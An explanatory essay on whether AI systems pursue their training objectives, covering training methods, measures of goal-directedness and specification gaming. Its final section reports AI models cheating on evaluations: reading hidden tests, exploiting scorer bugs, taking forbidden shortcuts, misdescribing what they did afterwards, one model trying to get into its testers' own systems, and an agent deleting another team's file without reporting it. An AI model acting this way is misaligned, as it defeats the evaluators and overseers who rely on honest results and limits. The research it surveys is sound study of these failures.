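# Do today's AI systems pursue the objectives they are trained on?

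## Objectives, training and trained systems

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get their behavior from examples or trial and error instead of rules written by a programmer. A developer chooses a number that measures how well the program does, such as the error in its predictions, the clicks it attracts or the points it scores in a game. The developer then runs a procedure that changes the program little by little to improve that number. Developers make recommendation feeds, game-playing programs and chatbots this way.

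Researchers disagree about whether a trained system itself pursues the objective it was trained on. A chatbot whose training favored answers that people rated highly might aim at high ratings, or at something that went along with high ratings during training, such as agreeing with the user. It might also have no real aim, only many habits learned in training. All three chatbots could earn the same score in training and behave very differently outside it. The question matters for safety because a well-known argument holds that AI systems pursue the objectives people give them, that people give them flawed ones, and that the damage will grow as the systems become more capable. Today's systems, even with their errors, offer some evidence on the first step of that argument.

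### The training objective

The *training objective* is the number that training pushes up or down. Engineers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. In practice it is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. For example, the operator of a video site may want viewers to be glad they came, but use clicks as the proxy because software can count them.

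Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers inside them, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process that adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each parameter θ, the software calculates how steeply the loss L would change if θ rose a little, and then moves θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

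θ ← θ − α · dL/dθ

Here α is the step size. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and the loss is (θ − 3)². The initial loss is 9 and its slope is −6, so a step with α = 0.1 moves θ to 0.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. After many steps, θ is close to 3. The developer keeps this final value and can delete the loss function, which was part of the training procedure.

### Learning to predict text

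A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the training process runs the model on an enormous body of text and penalizes it according to the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. This penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Researchers often convert the average loss into *perplexity* by taking its exponential. Average losses of 1.39 and 0.69 give perplexities of 4 and 2, equivalent to choosing among four or two equally likely tokens.

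Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Whatever one concludes about the models, the training procedure is good at lowering the loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on a fixed set of the company's own code held out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

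### Learning from reward

After pretraining, models go through *reinforcement learning* (RL). According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches them, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The system, called the *policy* in this setting, produces an answer or takes a series of actions. A *grader* scores the result, and the score is the reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make whatever came before a high reward more likely. Pretraining text contains the right answer at every position. A reward carries much less information, because it rates only what the policy did and doesn't show what another action would have earned.

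*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts the sources of reward for language models into human feedback, verifiable answers and rubrics. Human feedback usually means that people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict their preferences and then grades answers in their place. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be an ordinary program. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions exact matches with a known solution and unit tests, which run a piece of code and check its output. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so they are graded with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model judges one by one. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), for example, trains a fairly small model to mark each criterion as met or not met, then combines the marks into one score, with separate weights for hard rules and looser principles.

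*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run of this kind. It used 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, four fifths of them for training and the rest for evaluation. On the held-out prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The gain is modest and probably slightly overstated, because the same 81 prompts were used to choose which version of the model to keep. Answers also became a third shorter, a change the score does not show. The score on the training prompts peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined, so training does not reliably raise the score even on the prompts it uses.

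Commercial developers train on a larger scale. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the reinforcement learning behind its model MAI-Thinking-1 as designed for steady gains over many thousands of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that since January 2025, improvements have come more and more from what developers do after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Graders therefore shape current systems more than they did the chatbots of a few years ago.

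### The process and its product

All of this describes the *training process*, which optimizes because it measures a number and changes the parameters to improve it. The *trained system* is the program that remains when the process stops, and it may or may not optimize anything.

A policy with two possible actions, A and B, is enough to show the difference. It consists of two adjustable numbers, called logits, one for each action. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

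P(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The policy samples A, and the grader returns a reward of 1. The basic *policy-gradient* rule adds to each logit the product of the step size, the reward, and the slope of the log probability of the chosen action with respect to that logit. The slope is 1 − P(A) = 0.5 for z_A and −P(B) = −0.5 for z_B. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to about 0.73.

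The reward appears only once in this calculation, as a multiplier in the update rule. It never enters the policy, which here has no input and draws an action from its current probabilities. If the reward had been 0, the logits would not have changed. If B would have given a reward of 2, the update after choosing A would still have been the same, because B had not been tried. Over many trials the average update would favor B, and training would tend to produce a policy that picks B nearly every time, but the policy would never have compared the two rewards. Someone who saw only the finished policy might well say that it wants the larger reward, but nothing inside the policy would correspond to that description.

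Real networks are vastly bigger, and there the same difference between the training process and the trained system can have surprising results. Several different policies can earn the same reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two famous cases. A game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both scored well in training because, in the training data, running right did reach the coin and the hospital did help to predict the disease.

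None of this rules out a trained system that pursues its training objective. The two-action policy is too simple to represent a goal, but a large network might be able to. A language model's pretraining text includes material about reinforcement learning, and a coding agent can sometimes open the tests that will score it, so either could act on beliefs about the grader without ever receiving the reward as an input. Training might also produce a learned optimizer, a network that searches among options by some internal criterion, which could match the training objective or differ from it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. That is a claim about what training tends to produce, whereas the arithmetic above shows only that training on a reward does not automatically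 make an agent value it in this way.

### The worry about fixed objectives

The concern that machines will carry out the wrong objective is older than today's AI systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May. Much of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) deals with programs that played checkers, and it already contains the distinction between the training process and the resulting system. During a game, such a program gave numerical weights to factors like the pieces won or lost and their mobility, and played the move with the highest total. Between moves or games, it could review the record of earlier play and look for weights that corresponded better to won games than to lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs could beat the people who had written them.

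So winning affected how the program revised its weights, and the weights determined its moves. Wiener noticed that the machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, which fits this picture. They used the same strategy at every stage of the game, and a way of valuing pieces that suited a crowded board worked badly on a nearly empty one. An observer could describe this as failing to pursue victory, or as competently pursuing something that usually led to victory.

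Wiener worried more about the purposes people would give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped months earlier. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points while the country was destroyed, if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Because such machines act too fast for people to step in, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into them is the one "we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

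Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the worry its best-known modern form. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019), an article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which machines pursue a fixed objective that humans specify. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine to do great harm in pursuit of an incorrect objective, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He thinks social-media algorithms that maximize clicks already show this pattern. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) summarizes the model as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest."

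That phrase covers two different kinds of machine. A route planner uses a cost function as it runs to compare routes and returns the one with the lowest value, so it pursues its fixed objective by construction. Russell's other example is a reinforcement learner, which receives a reward function and, in his words, "learns a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards" (discounting makes later rewards count for less). This describes the aim of training. In practice, training stops well short of the maximum, and the resulting policy need not contain the reward function or anything like it. The claim that a trained network pursues the objective it was given is therefore a hypothesis that has to be tested.

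Part of Wiener's and Russell's concern holds whether or not AI systems pursue the objectives they are trained on. If clicks are a poor proxy for what viewers value, a training process that favors whatever gets clicks can produce a harmful feed even though nothing in the feed has clicks as its goal. But some of Russell's predictions require a system that has an objective while it is running and uses it to plan. For example, he expects a superintelligent machine to prevent people from switching it off, because it would foresee that it would fail at its objective once it was off.

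### Which systems count as evidence

Writers used to call existing AI systems *narrow*, meaning that each did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In 2022 Russell still contrasted narrow systems with a general-purpose AI that would quickly learn to do well at anything people do well. He did not think such an AI was close, and he found the language systems of the time brittle and often parrot-like. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by contrast, counts language models as general-purpose AI and keeps "narrow" for systems such as self-driving cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine but still fail at some basic tasks.

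An argument about what "today's narrow AI" reveals must therefore consider general language models as well as game-playing programs and recommendation feeds. Unlike the checkers program, which could not represent the people who built it or how they scored it, a current language model can explain how its developers trained it and what a grader is likely to reward.

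## What it means to pursue an objective, and how to test it

People say that a chess program pursues victory and that a chatbot pursues approval, and they may mean quite different things. At least five claims can hide behind the words "the system pursues its objective":

- *Shaping*: the objective shaped the system, because a training process or a designer used it to choose this system over others.
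- *Scoring*: the system does well on the objective.
- *As-if pursuit*: the system acts as though it were maximizing the objective, and goes on doing so in new conditions.
- *Search*: the system works through possible actions internally and picks the ones that do best by the objective.
- *Aiming at the score*: the system has the recorded number itself as its goal and would take any route to it, tampering included. Turner's name for such an agent is a reward optimizer.

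The claims get roughly stronger down the list. Writers often treat evidence for one as proof of the next, but each can be true while the next is false. For example, if a developer stops training a network after a few minutes, the objective has already shaped its parameters, but the network still scores badly. Other simple cases show the same for the rest of the list.

### Five hard cases

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle and arrived at the cap, which does this well. But the cap runs no procedure that compares outcomes, and if some water gets out, it does nothing to bring the water back.

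A thermostat does respond to changes. When someone opens a window in January, it turns on the heating, and it would do the same in weather its designer never imagined. This is as-if pursuit without search, because the device only compares a reading with a setting and flips a switch. The thermostat also shows that a goal can be hard to identify. With a candle under the sensor, it lets the room go cold, so "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" predicts its behavior better than "keep the room at 20 degrees". Still, it can change the reading only by switching the heating on or off, so it would never put a candle there itself.

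A chess program with hand-written search is a clear case of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible plans for ones that do well by some objective, and their formal definition of a learned optimizer builds on the same idea. A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it maximizes a stand-in for winning, a number that rates positions, as Wiener's checkers programs did. It searches for strong positions on the board and does not try to change the file where the tournament records its results.

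That program could run overnight on a million positions and store its chosen move for each one in a table. For those positions, the table gives the same moves as the program without any search. It contains no move for any other position. No experiment limited to the stored positions could distinguish the two, which is one reason Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than by its inputs and outputs.

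The text predictor is the hardest of the five. A language model fresh from pretraining has a low average error on both old and new text. A model could achieve this by predicting text well or by making the text easier to predict. Pretraining exercises only the first ability. The documents already exist, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and gradient descent never favors parameters for making the text easier to predict.

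Once a model is in use, its output becomes part of the text it continues. A model that pursued low error could then fill the page with a single word, since after a hundred repetitions the next one is nearly certain. In ordinary use, models answer the question instead. They do sometimes get stuck in loops. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) saw weaker models repeat the same output over and over, but in a task that called for the same command many times. A system pursuing predictable text would move toward such loops from almost any starting text. A text predictor is therefore better described as keeping its error low through its guesses, without acting on the world to make guessing easier. Hubinger and colleagues take a similar view of image classifiers, which training has optimized for low error but which do not, in general,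 optimize anything themselves.

| System and objective | Shaping | Scoring | As-if pursuit | Search | Aiming at the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap: keep water in | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat: hold a temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the heater's power | No | No |
| Chess program: win | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, using a stand-in | No |
| Move table: win | Yes | On stored positions | No | No | No |
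| Text predictor: low error | Yes | Yes | Only through its guesses | Not required | No sign of it |

### The triviality problem

As-if pursuit looks like the easiest of the stronger claims to check, since it concerns only behavior. Unfortunately, without further conditions it is true of everything. Take any system, and define a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each course of events) as follows:

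U = 1 if every action is the one this system would take, and 0 otherwise

If we define a system's objective as doing whatever the system does, the system always achieves it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. We learn nothing from an objective defined this way, because it is compatible with any behavior. A claim about a system's goals is useful only if the system's behavior could contradict it.

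One test is to disturb the system while it runs and see whether it still reaches the same result. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from a guess of 1 and adjusting it a little at each step. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down to the same answer, 1.414. Most software would crash or return a wrong result if a value were overwritten like this. But the program recovers from a narrower range of values than Flint allows. He counts every number the computer can represent as a possible starting point, but from a negative number the program settles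 at −1.414.

A ball in a valley passes the test, and so does a tree, which regrows after losing a branch. A satellite fails because a push leaves it in a new orbit, from which it doesn't tend to return. The bottle cap fails too, because the set of "target" states, with all the water inside, is no smaller than the set of starting states. So the test excludes trivial goals but includes things that nobody would say have a plan. Flint also asks how easily a system can be redirected. A tiny change to a robot's memory can send it to a different destination, but no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. By that measure, a thermostat with a dial is more like the robot than like the ball. The test suits systems that work over time. A program that found the root by algebra in one step would give the same answer but have no intermediate state to disturb.

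### Goals as predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take their remedy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. They turn the help into a number. In their example a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, left or right at random, and walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing of its goals gives each direction a probability of one half, and the average log probability of the mouse's actual move is then ln 0.5 = −0.69. Someone who supposes that the mouse values cheese at +1 and no cheese at −1 can use the rule

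P(move) = exp(β · U(move)) / sum of exp(β · U) over all moves

where β says how reliably the mouse acts on its preference. The best fit here is β = ln 2, which gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability rises to 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. The goal has improved the prediction by 0.19, out of a possible 0.69 for a mouse that never errs. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure ignores the sign of β.

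This avoids triviality as long as the goal concerns something other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse ends up with cheese. If the goal can refer to those actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score. The researchers note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. During pretraining, the predictor cannot affect the source documents, so it scores zero for the goal of making them predictable, however low its error.

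Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that an agent pursues it. When the researchers enlarged the goal area in a small grid world with a cliff, an optimal agent scored lower on the measure for that goal, because more policies would have reached it anyway. The measure's main weakness here is that it describes behavior only under the conditions tested. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" predict its training behavior equally well, and only a maze with blue doors would show which one it pursues.

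### Allowing for ability

A poor score may mean that a system lacks the skill and not the goal. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from at most five. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, record its errors, and use them to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully when building. Suppose random pairs would make a 15-centimeter tower on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17, and its towers reach 16. Its score is then 0.5, because it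 gained half of the extra height its skill allowed, and a model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does its best.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic through such tasks in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and all eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

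Those models are now well out of date, so the method matters more now than the scores. It also tests pursuit of the goal in the prompt rather than the training objective. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could come from a lack of goal-directedness or from a habit that training rewarded.

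Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that is desperate for cheese. If a black hole will pull in the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is optimal for a mouse that collects black holes. They concede that allowing for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with such cases. Their harder objection is that there are endless ways to describe a goal, some more specific than others. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

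That conclusion seems right when someone asks "what does this system want?" without proposing any candidate goals. It has less force when someone asks which of two stated goals better predicts a system's choices in situations where the two call for different actions. The answer still depends on which goals are compared, but either goal's predictions can turn out to be wrong.

### Short-sighted rewards and short-sighted models

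Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, ran a comparison of this kind on small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The networks played a guessing game in which one of four targets is the right answer. The player knows how likely each target is at the start, and has six tools that return noisy clues, with known odds for each clue. It can call tools, within a budget, or give its answer and end the game. A correct answer earns slightly less for every unit spent on tools, and a wrong one earns nothing. The odds, costs and budgets change from game to game, so no fixed sequence of calls works well in every game.

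The game is small enough for a computer program, the *optimal planner*, to work out the best possible play by reasoning backward from every possible ending. The researchers compare it with several alternatives, the most important of which is a *one-step rule*. This rule weighs answering now against answering after one more clue, and ignores anything further clues might add.

A simpler game shows how the one-step rule and a planner can behave differently. Say there are two targets, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and one tool that points to the right target 65% of the time. A single clue against the favorite lowers its probability only to about 0.56, so one clue can never change the answer. The one-step rule therefore answers at once and is right 70% of the time. Two clues against the favorite lower its probability to 0.40. A planner that calls the tool, and calls it again only if the first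 clue goes against the favorite, is right 74% of the time. If each call reduces the prize by 2%, the planner earns about 0.72 of the full prize per game, while the one-step rule earns 0.70.

The researchers trained separate copies of the network on different rewards and never showed these copies the best moves. *Outcome reward* came only at the end and depended on the answer and the amount spent. *One-step process reward* came after each action and counted only the immediate gain in confidence, minus the cost. A third reward also came after each action, but its intermediate bonuses added up to the same total whatever the network did, so the best strategy was the same as under outcome reward.

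To see which rival a network resembled, the researchers compared the probabilities that the network and each rival gave to actions. They used the *total variation distance*, which at a given point in a game is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two policies give to each action. If one policy calls a tool with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1, and another has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The researchers averaged it over 4,096 points where the rivals disagreed, which they had picked before looking at the networks. They also took 1,024 points where the planner and the one-step rule had different most probable actions, and counted how often each network chose the planner's action and how often it chose the rule's.

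| Reward in training | Distance from optimal planner | Distance from one-step rule | Chose planner's action | Chose one-step rule's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.043 | 0.182 | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step process | 0.219 | 0.047 | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Every step, same best strategy | 0.046 | 0.184 | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The networks trained on outcome reward behaved like planners, and those trained on one-step reward became short-sighted. The frequency of the reward made no difference, since the third version also gave a reward at every step. As the researchers credited actions with rewards further in the future, the networks moved from the one-step rule toward the planner. The short-sighted networks did not misunderstand the clues. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, recovered the current odds about equally well from both kinds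 of network.

Wu and colleagues also disturbed the networks, much as Flint recommends, by raising the number of remaining calls from two to four while leaving the clues and the available actions unchanged. This change should affect a planner but not a system that looks only one step ahead. Action probabilities shifted by 0.187 in the outcome-trained networks, 0.021 in the short-sighted networks, and 0.204 in the planner itself.

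This is very clean evidence that the networks pursue their training objective, in the as-if sense. Where one action was clearly best by a network's own training reward, both kinds chose it about 96% of the time. The short-sighted networks learned their objective well, but it was a poor proxy for winning the game. The comparison does not show whether either kind searches, because it only finds the nearest of a few candidates and does not reveal the computation inside the network. A planner that looks only two steps ahead was also fairly close to the outcome-trained networks, at 0.081.

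The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that read the game as ordinary text. On wordings not seen in training, the outcome-trained version was closer to the planner (a distance of 0.178) than to the one-step rule (0.245), while the version trained on one-step reward was closer to the one-step rule (0.153 versus 0.277). The match is looser than before, but the pattern is the same. Every version's prompt explained how the final answer would be scored, but the version trained on one-step reward was still short-sighted. In this experiment, the reward used in training predicted the model's choices better than the goal stated in its prompt.

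### A language model in a maze

Most language models get their immediate goal from a prompt, after many kinds of training unrelated to that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to full mazes. The researchers used a standard path-finding algorithm to find the shortest routes, then counted how many of the model's moves lay on one.

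The model's moves were correct 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor but got one move in three wrong in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model having merely learned a habit, such as drifting to the right as the coin-seeking agent in the previous section did.

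The model had more trouble with a useless object. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed but the key remained, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, with a key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt does not fully suppress this association. On this account, the model pursues the goal it was given, but the association still affects its moves.

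They then tested whether the model's wrong moves would have been right in the maze as the model represented it. They used a probe to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of its own position, the walls and the goal. The map was right about some 70% of squares and usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

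The figure is probably inflated. Some bad moves will fit a blurred map by chance, especially in open spaces where two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%). When the researchers altered the model's activity at single layers, in the places where the probe had found the map, its moves did not change. They changed only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before it outputs its move.

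## Systems that exploit the task as written

People who argue that AI systems optimize whatever their designers write down usually point to cases where a system does very well on the task as written, but in a way its designers did not want. Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*, and those who test language models often call it cheating. It differs from the failure of the language model in the maze, which had a clear goal and sometimes did not reach it.

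### The boat race

The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for getting around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

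The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

OpenAI gives no breakdown of the points, but a made-up example shows how circling can score higher than finishing. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat that finishes the course hits 36 of them, for a total of 3,600. If the three targets in the lagoon come back every ten seconds, a boat circling there earns 1,800 points a minute. It matches the finisher's score after two minutes and can keep earning points.

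DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate a problem with *shaping rewards*, which are payments along the way that make a task easier to learn. Such payments can change which policy is best. One way to avoid this is to give each position on the course a number, Φ, that rises toward the finish, and to pay the agent only for changes in that number (leaving discounting aside):

reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

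Under *potential-based* rewards, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses as much reward on one part of the loop as it gains on the rest, so it gains nothing by circling. But the targets in CoastRunners rewarded the boat every time it came around.

The agent scored higher than people on the measure used in training, so the case is very clear evidence of shaping and scoring. It is weaker evidence of as-if pursuit, because OpenAI did not report moving the targets or changing how quickly they came back. Those changes would have shown whether the agent had learned to go after points, in which case it would have adjusted, or had only learned a routine for this lagoon and would have kept circling with no targets to hit.

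### METR's tests of language models

The boat learned its trick because the points it collected were its training reward. In most tests of language models, the developer has already trained the model, and the testers score its work without changing its parameters, so the test score can't have taught the model to cheat on that test. If it cheats, the tendency comes from its earlier training, where a grader may have rewarded similar shortcuts, or from something in the task and its instructions.

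METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, found many such cases in OpenAI's o3. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The tasks were also harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to its tools. o3's cheating rate ranged from under 1% to 100% depending on the task, so no single figure describes how much it cheats.

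A year later, cheating made METR's main measurement of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost useless. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR estimates a *time horizon* from the results, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

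METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted runs with detected cheating as failures, as it normally does. The estimate was more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it excluded them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It did not publish a cheating percentage, but reported that the detected rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

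### Five models look for a flag

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on its own tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The report draws on cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The model is supposed to hack, but only within set limits. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, which AISI defined as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that was outside the task's scope or that the rules forbade.

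*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, the rates of attempted cheating were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably too large to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be. Another language model read the records of the runs to detect the attempts. It may have missed some, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the results as lower bounds.

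When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the action was allowed. AISI thinks the models may sometimes have genuinely misread the rules rather than knowingly exploited them. The models' written reasoning does not settle whether they did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, wrote no reasoning in 87%. But misunderstanding can't explain every case, because some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

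One episode looks much more like pursuit of a goal than anything the boat did. AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it unsolvable. A model given this task ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Other models also switched methods, sometimes within a single run. As-if pursuit predicts this kind of switching when the usual route is blocked. However, the goal of finding the flag came from the prompt, not from training.

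The wording of the task also strongly affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the baseline instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Listing forbidden behavior and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

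The drop in cheating fits two explanations. A model that cared only about the flag would have ignored the ban but might well have cheated less because of the threat of failure. A model that had misunderstood the limits would also have cheated less once they were spelled out. The move to infrastructure probing fits the first explanation better, although even the strictest rules may have left some models unsure what they covered.

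### Why the rates differ so much

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It lists the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design as 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

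Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That may have been carelessness about other people's property rather than an attempt to fool a scorer. Under AISI's definition, it would count only if the task's scope or rules excluded the deletion.

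| Test | What counts as cheating | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Improving a result through bugs in the environment or forbidden strategies | No percentage; time horizon of 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |
| AISI | Out-of-scope or forbidden actions taken as a shortcut to a goal | Attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| Kouremetis | Getting the answer from the web or the test's infrastructure instead of solving the task | 37.1% of passes under baseline instructions |
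| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

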